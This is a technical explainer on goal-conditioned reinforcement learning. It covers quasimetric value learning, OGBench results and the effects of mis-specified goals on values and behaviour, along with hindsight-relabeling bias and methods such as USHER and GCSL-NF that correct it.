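Another way to learn goal-conditioned values uses the fact that a detour can't be shorter than the shortest route. If d(s, g) is the smallest number of steps from s to g, then for any state w

d(s, w) + d(w, g) ≥ d(s, g)

This is the triangle inequality. In 2023, Wang, Torralba and colleagues used it as the basis for a learning method called quasimetric reinforcement learning. A quasimetric is a distance that can differ by direction, as it must if the corridor has a one-way door. The network's structure guarantees that the inequality holds for any three states, even before training.

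Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *OGBench*, write the objective as

maximize the average of d(s, g) over randomly paired states,
while keeping the average of (d(s, s′) − 1)² over recorded steps at or below ε²

where s′ is the state that followed s, and ε is a small number. The objective pushes all the states as far apart as possible, while the constraint keeps each recorded step at a length of about 1. In the corridor, the steps from A to B, B to C and C to D each have length 1, so the triangle inequality limits the distance from A to D to 3. Maximizing pushes it up to that limit, which is the correct answer.

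In a deterministic world with enough data, the output is therefore the cost-to-go for each pair of states, and its negative is the value when each step has a reward of −1. The method needs no rewards and doesn't build its targets from its own estimates. It could also give some warning of an unreachable goal, because the distance from s to g can grow without limit if no chain of recorded steps leads from s to g. But the same thing happens if a route exists and the data don't include it.

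### OGBench and the full state as the goal

OGBench is a benchmark for learning to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded data. It has 85 datasets in 8 types of environment, including mazes, robot manipulation and drawing. Park and colleagues tested six algorithms on it. The table gives success rates for three of them, one based on bootstrapping, one on contrastive learning and one on distances that satisfy the triangle inequality.

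| Task | Bootstrapped values (%) | Contrastive (%) | Distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in the largest maze | 0 | 27 | 68 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 34 | 83 | 75 |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 27 | 60 | 21 |
| Arm moving one cube | 68 | 19 | 5 |
| Arm solving a 3 × 3 button puzzle | 95 | 3 | 1 |

No method works best on every task. Bootstrapping did much better on the two arm tasks and worse in most of the mazes, and Park and colleagues don't know why.

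OGBench uses the whole state as the goal. Its designers chose this because it requires no human judgment about which parts matter, so the same objective applies to any unlabeled data. The success tests do involve such judgments, however, so the agent trains on a more specific goal than the one it is scored on. In the mazes, the tests check only the position of the robot's body, which for the four-legged robot is two of the 29 numbers in its state. In the arm tasks, they check only the objects, and they ignore the orientation of cubes.

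Whole-state goals also change what relabeling does. For the bootstrapped method, 50% of the training goals for the value function come from later in the same episode, 30% are random states, and 20% are the current state. The reward is 0 only if the state matches the goal exactly, and −1 otherwise. In a continuous world, two recorded states almost never match in all 29 numbers, so nearly all of the zero rewards come from the 20% of cases in which the program sets the current state as the goal. The method has to learn about more distant goals by bootstrapping from those cases.

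Park and colleagues also provide versions of the tasks with goals that include only the parts the test checks, but they didn't run their six algorithms on these versions, so their results alone can't show how much the extra detail lowers performance.

They also found that results depend on the choice of goals and data. On an older maze benchmark with a single test goal, the bootstrapped method beat the distance method by 64% to 37% on one dataset. With five test goals and new data in the same maze, the distance method won by 75% to 34%. Testing on one goal can therefore mislead when an agent is supposed to reach any goal. On the task with one cube, success fell from 99% to 6% when the demonstrations contained no random errors, because a method that learns from reached states needs the wider variety of states that noisy demonstrations visit.

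Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026, though not always for its original purpose. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses versions that fix one goal and relabel the data with a reward for that goal. In the arm tasks, the reward is minus the number of unfinished subtasks, so someone has again decided which parts of the state matter.

### Borrowing actions from other goals

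Hindsight relabeling tells the agent which actions led to the goals it achieved, but it may provide no example at all for the goal it was commanded to reach. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, try to fill this gap by borrowing actions from other goals. In the earlier example, the box visited 10, 20, 40 and 30 on the way to a commanded goal of 60. Their program looks up what a slightly older copy of the policy would do for each visited goal and averages the answers. The result is a set of plausible actions, called a prior. The policy π then learns to maximize

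average Q(s, a, g) − α · (imitation penalty) − β · KL(prior ‖ π)

The first term favors actions with high values. The second penalizes the policy for giving low probability to actions that led to achieved goals in the relabeled data. The third uses KL, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and is large if the policy nearly rules out an action to which the prior gives substantial probability. The numbers α and β set the strength of the two penalties. Lei and colleagues prove that the prior covers at least every action that could appear in the relabeled data for the same goal, and they report better results than earlier relabeling methods on navigation and manipulation tasks.

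Their reasoning assumes that an agent in any state that satisfies a goal can reach every other state that satisfies it, and that all these states are about equally good starting points for other goals. This is reasonable for a robot that stands at the right spot but faces the wrong way, since it can turn around. The assumption fails if the goal is a cube on a tray and the arm can get it there either with or without knocking a glass off the bench and breaking it. Both resulting states satisfy the goal, but the agent can't restore the broken glass. An under-specified goal can therefore violate the assumption as well as admit states the designer would reject.

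### Giving the policy a direction

In contrastive learning, the policy usually receives the goal as plain coordinates, which ignore walls just as plain distance does. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from October 2026, use the contrastive network's own internal map instead. Let ψ be the part of the network that turns a goal into a list of numbers, and let q(s) be the goal that the current state achieves. For a target y, they compute

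v = ψ(y) − ψ(q(s))

and give the policy the length of v and its direction, along with the full state. The network learns ψ from paths the agent has traveled, so the direction can reflect the way around a wall.

The agent's target changes between training and use. While collecting data, the agent heads for a waypoint, which the program picks every 25 steps by scoring 32 previously visited states against the final goal. When the policy learns from stored data, the target is a state the agent reached later in the same episode, as in hindsight relabeling. After training, the target is the final goal.

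Swaminathan and colleagues compared this with ordinary contrastive learning on nine simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The new method had a higher average success rate on seven of them. The largest gain, from 4.4% to 55.4%, was on an easy pushing task. A policy network of the same size with plain coordinates reached 4.7%, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. On a task in which a four-legged robot moves a ball, success fell from 22.6% to 12.9%, but sending the agent directly toward the final goal during training brought it back to 21.4%.

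Which version looks better can depend on what the designer means by reaching a goal. On a harder pushing task, the version without waypoints got the object to the goal at least once in 69.0% of episodes, compared with 47.7% for the version with waypoints. But the object stayed at the goal longer with waypoints, for an average of 281 steps out of 1,000 compared with 247. The instruction "put the object at the target" could mean getting it there, which favors the version without waypoints, or keeping it there, which favors the version with them.

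To test whether the policy uses the direction, Swaminathan and colleagues changed only that input in trained policies. In one test, a simulated robot that could thrust forward and turn, but not move sideways, had to drive through a U-shaped maze. It succeeded in 45.8% of attempts with the learned direction and 0.2% with the direction reversed. The test covered 504 combinations of three policies, 42 start and goal pairs, and four initial headings, so 0.2% corresponds to a single success if each combination ran once. Directions toward the wrong goal also reduced success substantially. In a separate puck-pushing test, reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still touched the puck often.

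This is strong evidence that the direction controls where these policies go. It also means the policy offers little protection against a mistake in the goal. The robot in the maze received the full state as input throughout, but could not use it to correct a direction that pointed the wrong way.

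## How a wrong goal changes the values: derivations

How much harm a wrong goal does depends on how far it shifts the values and whether the shift changes any of the agent's moves. Both can be calculated exactly in the simplest setting, where every action has a predictable result and every step carries a penalty of 1. Results from published work are labeled with their authors' names or titles. The other steps, including the ledge, corridor and added-steps examples, are original derivations that a reader can check by hand.

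### Larger and smaller goal sets

Let d(s, g) again be the smallest number of steps from s to g. The cost-to-go for a goal set G is the distance to its nearest member:

J(s, G) = min over g in G of d(s, g)

*Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows the same for discounted values. When outcomes are predictable, the value of a goal that many states satisfy equals the value of the best of those states.

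The minimum is taken over the states in G, so removing a state from G either raises it or leaves it unchanged, and adding one either lowers it or leaves it unchanged. In every state, therefore, an over-specified goal can make the task look harder than it is but never easier, and an under-specified goal can do only the opposite.

Puzzle solvers apply the same reasoning to moves. In the sliding-tile puzzle, a tile can move only into the empty space. *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* (2011) explains that without this rule, every tile could move straight to its place, and the total number of moves would never exceed what the real puzzle needs. This underestimate is useful for guiding a search because the search must still obey the real rules and reach the real goal. An under-specified goal also produces underestimates, but it lets the agent stop at a state the designer would reject.

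### A goal in the wrong place

A misplaced goal can push the costs in either direction, but the triangle inequality limits how far.

Let g be the intended goal and h the specified one. The agent can always reach h by going to g first, and the other way round:

d(s, h) ≤ d(s, g) + d(g, h)
d(s, g) ≤ d(s, h) + d(h, g)

The error in the distance from s to the goal is d(s, h) − d(s, g). It is at most d(g, h) by the first line and at least −d(h, g) by the second. Its size is therefore at most the larger of the two one-way distances between the goals. It can get that large, since the error is d(g, h) when the agent is at g and −d(h, g) when it is at h. *AAC* (2026), a paper on route planning, uses the same inequalities to estimate distances from a few landmarks.

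The error in discounted values is also limited. With a reward of 1 on arrival, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) writes the best possible value as γ^d, where d is the fewest steps to the goal, so each extra step multiplies the value by γ. If the wrong goal and the correct goal are three steps apart in both directions and γ = 0.9, every value is between 0.73 and 1.37 times the correct value.

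This is reassuring if the agent can travel easily between the two goals. But suppose a designer wants a robot to go to the edge of a ledge and, when marking the destination on a map, accidentally clicks on the ground just below it. The robot can drop from the ledge in one step but cannot climb back.

| Robot's position | Steps to the intended goal (ledge) | Steps to the specified goal (ground) |
|---|---|---|
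| On the ledge | 0 | 1 |
| On the ground | Infinite | 0 |

The two states are neighbors, yet the error on the ground is infinite. A robot that starts at its intended goal steps off the ledge and gets stuck on the ground. If the designer instead wants the ground but clicks on the ledge, a robot on the ground gets an infinite cost for a task it has already finished. That mistake is much easier to notice, because an infinite cost suggests a problem, while costs of 1 and 0 look normal.

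A learner that assumes distances are the same in both directions would not represent the ledge at all. In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) compared learning methods on a car that has to get up a hill, where gravity makes the two directions very different. They divided the car's position and speed into a grid of 160 × 160 cells to compute the true distances. Only their method, which allows for asymmetry, recovered those distances accurately both for a single goal and for many goals.

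### A small error that ruins the task

The size of a value error is also a poor predictor of what the agent will do. For example, in a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 10, the intended goal might be cell 10, while the success test accepts both cell 0 and cell 10.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to intended goal | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
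| Steps to specified goal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Size of error | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's move | Stop | Left | Left | Left | Left | Either | Right | Right | Right | Right | Stop |

The values for cells 5 to 10 are exactly correct, so checking only that half of the corridor would reveal no error. From cells 1 to 4, the agent walks to the wrong end and never reaches cell 10, even though the value at cell 4 is off by only 2 steps. The agent still passes its own success test every time.

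The error at cell 4 is small because the two ends are almost equally far away. It measures only the difference between the two distances, not how bad it is to end up at the wrong end. In a corridor with one more cell, numbered 0 to 11, the error at cell 5 is a single step, but the agent there still walks the wrong way.

Cell 5 in the original corridor has the correct value, but the agent may still choose the wrong move there because both neighbors have a specified cost of 4, so the choice is a tie. Hansson and Wahlberg (2026) explain in *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that an agent chooses a move by comparing the states it could go to next, so the accuracy of the current state's value doesn't determine the choice.

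They also prove that if every step costs 1 and every estimate is off by less than half a step, an agent that always takes the best-looking move is certain to reach the goal. If the largest error is ε and the best possible average is V steps, the agent needs at most V / (1 − 2ε) steps on average. For a 20-step trip with errors of up to 0.02, the bound is 20.83 steps. The guarantee can fail once errors reach half a step. In their example, the agent can either stay put, 2 steps from the goal, or move to a state 1 step away. Both distances are estimated at 1.5, so staying looks as good as moving and the agent may stay forever.

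That guarantee is useful for the small random errors of a neural network, but it gives almost no protection against a wrong goal. Shortest-path costs are whole numbers, so a wrong goal that changes a finite cost changes it by at least one step. The guarantee can therefore apply only where the wrong goal leaves the costs correct, as it does for an agent that starts in cells 6 to 10.

An older bound on the loss from value errors holds in the corridor but is too loose to be informative. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that with discounting, small errors cannot produce arbitrarily bad performance. *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) gives the bound as 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest value error. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the largest error is at cell 0, where the value is 1 but should be 0.35. The bound is therefore 11.7,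 although no policy can lose more than 1.

Discounting can also make a complete failure look mild. At cell 4 the agent loses only 0.53 in value, even though it never finishes the task. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, warns that with discounting, a policy that goes in circles forever has a finite total cost, which may be lower than the cost of reaching the goal. At γ = 0.9, circling forever at a cost of 1 per step costs 10 in total, which is less than any route whose first step costs 12.

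Large errors can be harmless, too. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), researchers corrupted the information about distant goals in simulated mazes. In three additional test settings, stronger corruption did not steadily lower success. Success fell most clearly in one maze, from 43% without corruption to between 15% and 32% with it, but those results varied widely and each corrupted version was trained only twice.

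A false goal can also lie on the way to the real one. If the success test accepts cells 7 and 10, an agent starting at cell 0 makes seven correct moves and stops three cells short. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the outcome can be worse. Their agent waits a long time in a common state, passes through a waypoint with a reward of −1 per step, collects a large reward M, and returns to the common state. Suppose someone mistakenly gives the waypoint a reward of M/20 because it leads to M. If M is 100 and the wait averages 100 steps, staying at the waypoint appears to earn 5 per step, while continuing around the loop earns about 1. The agent therefore stays, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

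### Three extra steps that change nothing

When the test accepts cells 7 and 10, every cost from cell 0 to cell 7 is 3 too low. An over-specified goal can raise the costs by the same amount and do no harm.

Suppose cell 10 is the tray from the earlier example and the robot is carrying the cube to it. The specified goal also requires the arm to be folded as in the photograph, which takes three steps once the cube is down. From cell 4, the goal is now 9 steps away instead of 6, and from cell 9 it is 4 steps away instead of 1. The distance rises by 3 at every cell before arrival, so comparisons between neighboring cells come out the same and the robot's moves to the tray don't change. With discounting, every value before arrival is multiplied by the same factor, 0.73 at γ = 0.9, which also preserves the order.

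The general reason is that an over-specified goal set lies inside the intended one, so every route to it from outside must enter the intended set first. If the remaining cost is the same wherever the agent enters, it adds the same constant to the total cost from every state outside the intended set.

Someone who watched the robot only until it put the cube down could not detect the extra requirement. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this problem in general and works out exactly which changes to a reward leave the optimal behavior unchanged. Someone who sees only optimal behavior can't distinguish between rewards that differ only in those ways.

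The extra steps stop being harmless in several situations:

- *The extra cost depends on where the agent arrives.* Say the near side of the tray is 4 steps away and folding the arm there takes 6 more, while the far side is 5 steps away and folding there takes 3. The totals are 10 and 8, so the robot takes the longer way to the tray. The detour can never exceed the difference in folding costs, which is 3 here.
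- *Attempts have a time limit.* With a limit of 12 steps, a robot starting at cell 0 delivers the cube in time but can't fold its arm in time. It gets no reward for a delivery the designer would have accepted.
- *The extra requirement is impossible.* If the arm cannot fold at all, every cost is infinite and no move looks better than any other.
- *The extra steps do damage.* The arm may knock over a glass as it folds, and the success test doesn't check the glass.
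- *The values are learned and noisy.* At γ = 0.9, three extra steps shrink the gap between neighboring cells by 27%, so a smaller estimation error is enough to reverse a choice.

Three steps is a mild example. Vélez García and colleagues measured much greater damage in simulation when the agent had to match a robot's entire state.

### Why consistent values can't expose a wrong goal

We can check a table of costs with the backup rule that produced it. Every non-goal state should cost one more than its cheapest neighbor. In the corridor with two accepted ends, the specified costs pass this check at every cell. For example, cell 5 costs 5, and its neighbors cost 4.

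Hansen cites a standard theorem that the backup equation for a given terminal state has exactly one solution, as long as some policy is sure to reach that state and any policy that might never reach it has infinite cost. If the goal is wrong, that solution is the set of correct costs for the wrong goal, and more training will only bring a network closer to them.

In the corridor, the wrong costs violate the equation for the *intended* goal only at cell 0. Its specified cost is 0, but if it were an ordinary cell, it would have to cost one more than cell 1, which makes 2. The costs of cells 1 to 4 are also wrong, but they satisfy the equation because each is exactly one more than the cost of its cheapest neighbor. In general, the equations for two goal sets differ only at states that belong to one set and not the other. An engineer could therefore check every state except cell 0 without finding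 a violation. To catch the error, the engineer would have to check cell 0 and already know that it shouldn't count as success.

In practice, this check can miss even errors in learning. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) examines the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the backup equation, for the discounted values of a fixed policy. At each state, the Bellman error equals the value error there minus γ times the average value error at the next state, so errors in the same direction largely cancel. At γ = 0.99, values that are all too high by 100 have a Bellman error of only 1. If the data leave out some of the steps the policy would take, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the equation perfectly on that data. In the paper's experiments, the method that directly minimized the Bellman error got the lowest Bellman error but not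 the most accurate values, even with a million steps recorded under the policy itself.

The shape of the values can't reveal that a goal is wrong. For a single goal, Wang and colleagues point out that any function is the correct value function for some environment. Values for many goals must obey the triangle inequality, so a violation shows that the learner has made a mistake. But correct distances to every state obey it, including the distances to a state that somebody later picks as the goal by mistake.

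### What each method can reveal

Some goal errors do produce a sign of trouble during training or use. Which ones depends on how the method works.

| Method | Possible sign of trouble | Goal error that can cause it | Goal error that gives no sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autodidactic iteration | The search never finds the goal | The goal is unreachable from the real starting position | A wrong goal the search can reach |
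| Reverse curriculum | No starting states remain to build on | The reference state is far from passing the success test | The reference state and test are wrong together |
| Hindsight relabeling | The agent keeps failing at commanded goals | The commanded goals are unreachable | A wrong goal the agent can reach |
| Goal-conditioned distances | A distance grows without limit | No recorded route leads to the goal | A wrong goal with a recorded route |

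Poor training or missing data can cause every one of these signs as well, so none of them proves that the goal is wrong.

Suppose the reference state in autodidactic iteration is a Rubik's cube that someone has taken apart and put back together with one corner twisted. No sequence of turns connects it to an ordinary cube. Scrambling it still produces plenty of training positions that can be solved back to the twisted cube, and the network can correctly learn how many turns each one needs. The mistake appears only when the program searches from an ordinary cube and never finishes. If the reference state is instead an ordinary cube in a checkerboard pattern, the program turns every cube into a checkerboard and reports success.

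DeepXube also lets the user define a goal without giving an example. Agostinelli explains that the goal for a chemistry problem can be a list of properties that a molecule should have. If no molecule had all of them, no state would get the target of 0, so the cost estimates would increase without limit, as they do for a pit with no way out. That increase would be a useful warning, but it never appears if DeepXube takes its training goals from the ends of random walks, because those goals are all reachable.

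Hindsight relabeling with the final state makes every episode a success, whatever the tolerance or mask, because the success test compares that state with itself. Vélez García and colleagues state the general principle that a state the agent reached is evidence that it can reach every goal set containing that state. The box that stopped at 30 centimeters is a success for "at 30", for "between 20 and 40" and for "anywhere on the table", so the relabeled data can't show which of these goals the designer wanted.

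The method from Vélez García and colleagues offers a way to look for over-specified goals. It trains one model on many different masks, some random and some covering the whole state, and the user chooses a mask afterward. Dropping a requirement can never increase the true number of steps needed, so comparing masks with and without a requirement shows how many steps it adds. If the robot needs 13 steps to match the cube and the arm but 10 to match only the cube, matching the arm's pose adds 3 steps. A designer who sees that an irrelevant requirement adds many steps can drop it without retraining. The comparison depends on the accuracy of the learned estimates, and they caution that the model may not learn rare masks reliably.

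Reverse curriculum generation comes closest to checking the goal, because it uses a reference state and a success test that could conflict. Florensa and colleagues' program starts by giving the reference state a success rate of 1 without testing it. If the reference state would fail the test and the states that pass are far away, the robot starts near the reference state and fails every time. Every success rate is then 0, so the program discards all its starting states and training stalls at once.

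A smaller disagreement may go unnoticed. If some random walks from the reference state end close to the true goal set, the robot succeeds from there and the curriculum grows from those states instead, which corrects the mistake. An extremely loose success test can also stall the curriculum. If the robot passes from almost every starting state, its success rates exceed the upper limit of 0.9 and the program discards those states too.

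In the experiments by Florensa and colleagues, however, the reference state always passed the test, because the test accepted any state close enough to it. If the photograph is out of date because someone has moved the tray, such a test is wrong too, and the robot learns to put the cube on the bare bench from farther and farther away without stalling. To get a warning, the designer would need a test that doesn't depend on the photograph, such as a weight sensor in the tray.

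## When relabeling mistakes luck for success

An agent that has reached a state once may not be able to reach it reliably. If an action works one time in ten, the record of that one success looks the same as a record of an action that works every time. Hindsight relabeling collects such successes, so its value estimates can be too high even when the goal and the success test are right. Researchers call this overestimate *hindsight bias*.

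### A gamble against a safe route

Suppose an agent has to get to a place called B and can do so in two ways. A gamble reaches B in one step with probability 0.1 and otherwise drops the agent into a pit, which ends the episode. A longer route takes 12 steps and always works. B is always the commanded goal, and the program relabels 80% of the stored data with the state in which the episode ended. After 1,000 gambles, the records look like this:

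| | Ended in B | Ended in the pit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 records that keep the goal B | 20, with goal B | 180, with goal B |
| 800 relabeled records | 80, with goal B | 720, with goal "pit" |

The learner now has 280 gambles with goal B, and 100 of them succeeded. It therefore estimates the chance of success at 36%, but the true chance is 10%. If the true chance is p, the estimate is p / (0.2 + 0.8p).

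With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount of 0.9 per step, the gamble appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.32, but its true value is 0.09. The safe route is worth 0.9¹² = 0.28, and relabeling doesn't change that because the route always ends in B. The agent therefore picks the gamble and fails nine times out of ten. Every record is accurate, but relabeling removes 720 of the 900 failures from the estimate of how often the gamble reaches B. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

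The agent's preference depends on the amount of relabeling. With k relabeled copies for every original, relabeling multiplies the apparent odds of success by k + 1. In the example, k = 4, so odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 9. At k = 3, the gamble appears to be worth 0.277, and the agent narrowly prefers the safe route. At k = 8, the gamble appears to be worth 0.45. Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results with k at 4 or 8, on tasks where chance played little part.

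### Why the bias needs chance

*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that relabeling does not bias Q-learning in a deterministic environment if every goal is reachable from every starting state. When an action can have only one result, choosing the goal afterward can't change how often each result appears. Relabeling affects only which goals the learner practices and how often. The average update still moves the estimates toward the correct bootstrapped targets, but a neural network may still not converge.

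The proof covers one-step targets. Some methods add up the rewards from several recorded steps to learn faster. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) shows that this causes a separate bias, even when outcomes don't depend on chance. The agent may have chosen the later actions while pursuing another goal, so the total doesn't measure how well it could pursue the new goal.

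Blier and Ollivier give a counterexample for random environments. They take any environment with a finite number of states and add an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Relabeling treats the jump as a good way to reach whichever state the agent lands in. They prove that the learner overestimates the jump's value for every goal.

The error can be large. With 100 states and commanded goals spread evenly over them, the jump reaches a given goal 1% of the time. If the program relabels 80% of the records with the final state, the learner estimates that chance at about 80%. In experiments, an agent trained with relabeling learned to jump every time.

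Their alternative, δ-DQN, makes two changes to its estimates after each recorded step. First, it raises the value of the current state and action for the one goal that the current state achieves. Then it draws a goal at random and moves the value for that goal toward the discounted estimate from the next state. The first change supplies a reward the agent would otherwise almost never receive. Because the random goal doesn't depend on what happened, lucky outcomes are no more common in training than in reality.

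δ-DQN learned in the environment with the freeze action. But it failed on a simulated pushing task that relabeling solved, and on high-dimensional versions of the test environment. Blier and Ollivier blame the high variance of its updates and the difficulty of fitting values that are huge near the goal and tiny elsewhere. Without the freeze action, relabeling learned fastest, even though every move in their main test environment included some random noise.

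### Giving the failures more weight

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) keeps relabeling but changes how much each record counts. The correct weight is the true frequency of an outcome divided by its frequency among records with the same goal. For the gamble, a success gets 0.1 / 0.357 = 0.28 and a failure gets 0.9 / 0.643 = 1.4. The 100 successes then count as 28 and the 180 failures as 252, which restores the true success rate of 10%.

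A learner doesn't know the true frequencies, so USHER trains its network to predict which goals relabeling will pick. Let h(g | s, a) be the chance that it picks goal g after action a in state s, and h(g | s′) the chance once the next state s′ is known. The weight is

W = h(g | s, a) / [ α h(g | s, a) + (1 − α) h(g | s′) ]

where α is the share of records whose goal doesn't depend on the outcome. In the example, α is 200/280 and h(B | s, a) is 0.1. After a success h(B | s′) is 1, and after a failure it is 0, which gives the same weights of 0.28 and 1.4. If α were 0, failures would need an infinite weight, because none of them would have the goal B. USHER therefore draws some goals at random from all possible goals.

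Extreme weights make learning erratic, so Schramm and colleagues limit them. A range of about 0.77 to 1.3 worked best. In the example, these limits would lower the estimated chance only to 25%, but the gamble would then be worth 0.22, low enough for the agent to choose the safe route.

They compared USHER with ordinary relabeling on several tasks in which chance matters:

| Task | Role of chance | Ordinary relabeling | USHER |
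|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a shortcut | A risky square stops the robot 75% of the time | Took the shortcut | Took the safe route |
| Car at a traffic light | The light starts on a random color | Ran the red light | Waited |
| Robot throwing a ball | Wind blows half the time | 55% success | 75% success |
| Wheeled robot, simulated | The short route may be blocked | About 50% success | Nearly 100% success |
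| Wheeled robot, physical | The short route may be blocked | 4 of 10 goals | 6 of 10 goals |

The simulated results are good evidence that the bias changes behavior and that the weights help. The physical result adds little, since a difference of two goals in ten could easily be chance. The physical robot also replayed action sequences from the simulator, so it could not react to what it encountered. On three deterministic arm tasks, USHER matched ordinary relabeling, as expected from Blier and Ollivier's proof. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

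An earlier correction, bias-corrected HER, is more doubtful. *Addressing Hindsight Bias in Multigoal Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also reweights the relabeled data, and it reports better results than several leading methods on robotics tasks. Schramm and colleagues, who cite a 2021 version of the paper, believe its derivation is wrong because it assumes that the chance of each next state doesn't depend on the goal in the record. In the gamble, the chance of landing in B is 10% overall but 100% among records relabeled with B, so the assumption fails. If they are right, the method may still perform well, but its proof doesn't show that it removes the bias.

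### Imitating whatever worked

*Goal-conditioned supervised learning* doesn't use a value function. It relabels each recorded action a, taken in state s, with a goal g′, which is a state the agent reached later. It then trains the policy to choose a when given s and g′, by maximizing the average of log π(a | s, g′).

Its data contain only successes, so one might expect it to suffer more from luck. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, derive what it actually learns:

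new policy(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, a, g) × β(a | s)

Here β is the agent's average behavior across all its commanded goals, and Q is the value of the action under that behavior. An action that rarely works appears in few successes, so the policy seldom imitates it.

If B is the only commanded goal, this solves the gambling problem. Suppose the agent starts by gambling half the time, always completes the safe route once it sets out, and stays at B when it arrives. The values are 0.09 for gambling and 0.28 for the safe route, so after one round of training it gambles 24% of the time. Two more rounds, each with new data, reduce this to 9% and then 3%. Eysenbach and colleagues show that with a single commanded goal and exact updates, repeating this process leads to the best policy.

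But a learner that trains once on somebody else's data copies that person's habits. Suppose 95 of every 100 recorded attempts were gambles that succeed one time in ten, and the other 5 took the safe route, which always succeeds. The gambles produced 9.5 arrivals on average and the safe route produced 5, so, ignoring discounting, a learner that imitates the successful attempts gambles about two-thirds of the time. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) makes the same point about learners that imitate actions followed by a high reward. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others give random rewards, and such a learner fails to settle on the certain reward even with infinite data. The paper proves that this kind of imitation is reliable only for goals whose achievement doesn't depend on chance.

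Commanding several goals causes a different problem, because β mixes actions meant for all of them. In one example from Eysenbach and colleagues, an agent has three actions and three tasks. The third task succeeds 30% of the time with action 1 and 40% of the time with action 3. Suppose the agent already uses action 3, the best one, for this task, and its policies for the three tasks together use each action equally often. After one round of imitation, it chooses action 1 for the third task 3/7 of the time and action 3 4/7 of the time, so its success rate falls from 40% to 36%. In the paper's run of this example, repeated training left two of the three policies worse than at the start. In another example, with two tasks, a single round reduced the reward by 13%.

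They fix this by training a second policy to imitate every recorded action, regardless of goal. They divide the goal-conditioned policy by this second policy, which cancels β, and multiply the result by the agent's previous policy for the same goal. With this change, the agent in the three-task example would keep choosing action 3. Their convergence proof also requires discarding data that the agent would have been much more or less likely to produce under the new goal, but they found this unnecessary in practice.

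On five standard tasks, the fix improved results by a median of only 3%. The median gain was 149% when the researchers skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals. They suggest the standard tasks may be accidentally easy because their data are nearly balanced.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of methods that give the agent a goal and a number of steps in which to reach it. The paper proves that repeated imitation finds the best policy in a deterministic environment and, under certain conditions, stays close to it when there is only a little randomness. In an environment that is already random, a tiny change in the probabilities can make performance change abruptly. The proofs assume a finite environment and exact learning, so they don't cover errors from neural networks or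 limited data.

### Learning from the failed goal as well

Relabeling a failure discards the information that the action didn't achieve the commanded goal. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) introduces GCSL-NF, a method that keeps this information. It trains a network to estimate the chance that an action will reach a goal, using each attempt twice, once as a success at reaching a later state and once as evidence about the original goal.

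For the second use, the program needs a measure of how close the attempt came to the commanded goal. It gets this by training another network on recorded paths to predict whether two states were within a few steps of each other. If the final state was far from the commanded goal, the target for the actions that led there is close to 0.

This should reduce hindsight bias but not remove it. With equal weights, a perfect measure of closeness, and no discounting or regularization, the estimated chance of the gamble succeeding would be 2p / (1 + p), or 18%. That is still nearly twice the true figure, because each success counts twice and each failure only once.

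Zhang and colleagues tested GCSL-NF mainly on bad habits, not on gambles. In one test, they first trained each agent to move right regardless of its goal. GCSL-NF and contrastive learning recovered almost completely, but ordinary goal-conditioned supervised learning kept relabeling its rightward moves as successes and never unlearned the habit. In a separate test, GCSL-NF did better with both kinds of feedback than with either alone.

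Their comparison with hindsight relabeling is less convincing. They report that relabeling with DDPG failed to learn a standard pushing task, but Andrychowicz and colleagues solved a similar task almost perfectly with the same combination. The failure may come from the settings rather than the method.

### How often the bias matters

With 80% relabeling and a single commanded goal, the formula from the first example gives these estimates:

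| True chance of success | 99% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance | 99.8% | 83% | 36% | 5% |

The bias hardly affects reliable actions. It does the most damage when an action often fails, the failure is hard to undo, and a safer alternative exists. This fits the results from Schramm and colleagues on a simulated car, where relabeling worked well with a little noise but overestimated the chance of success more as the noise increased.

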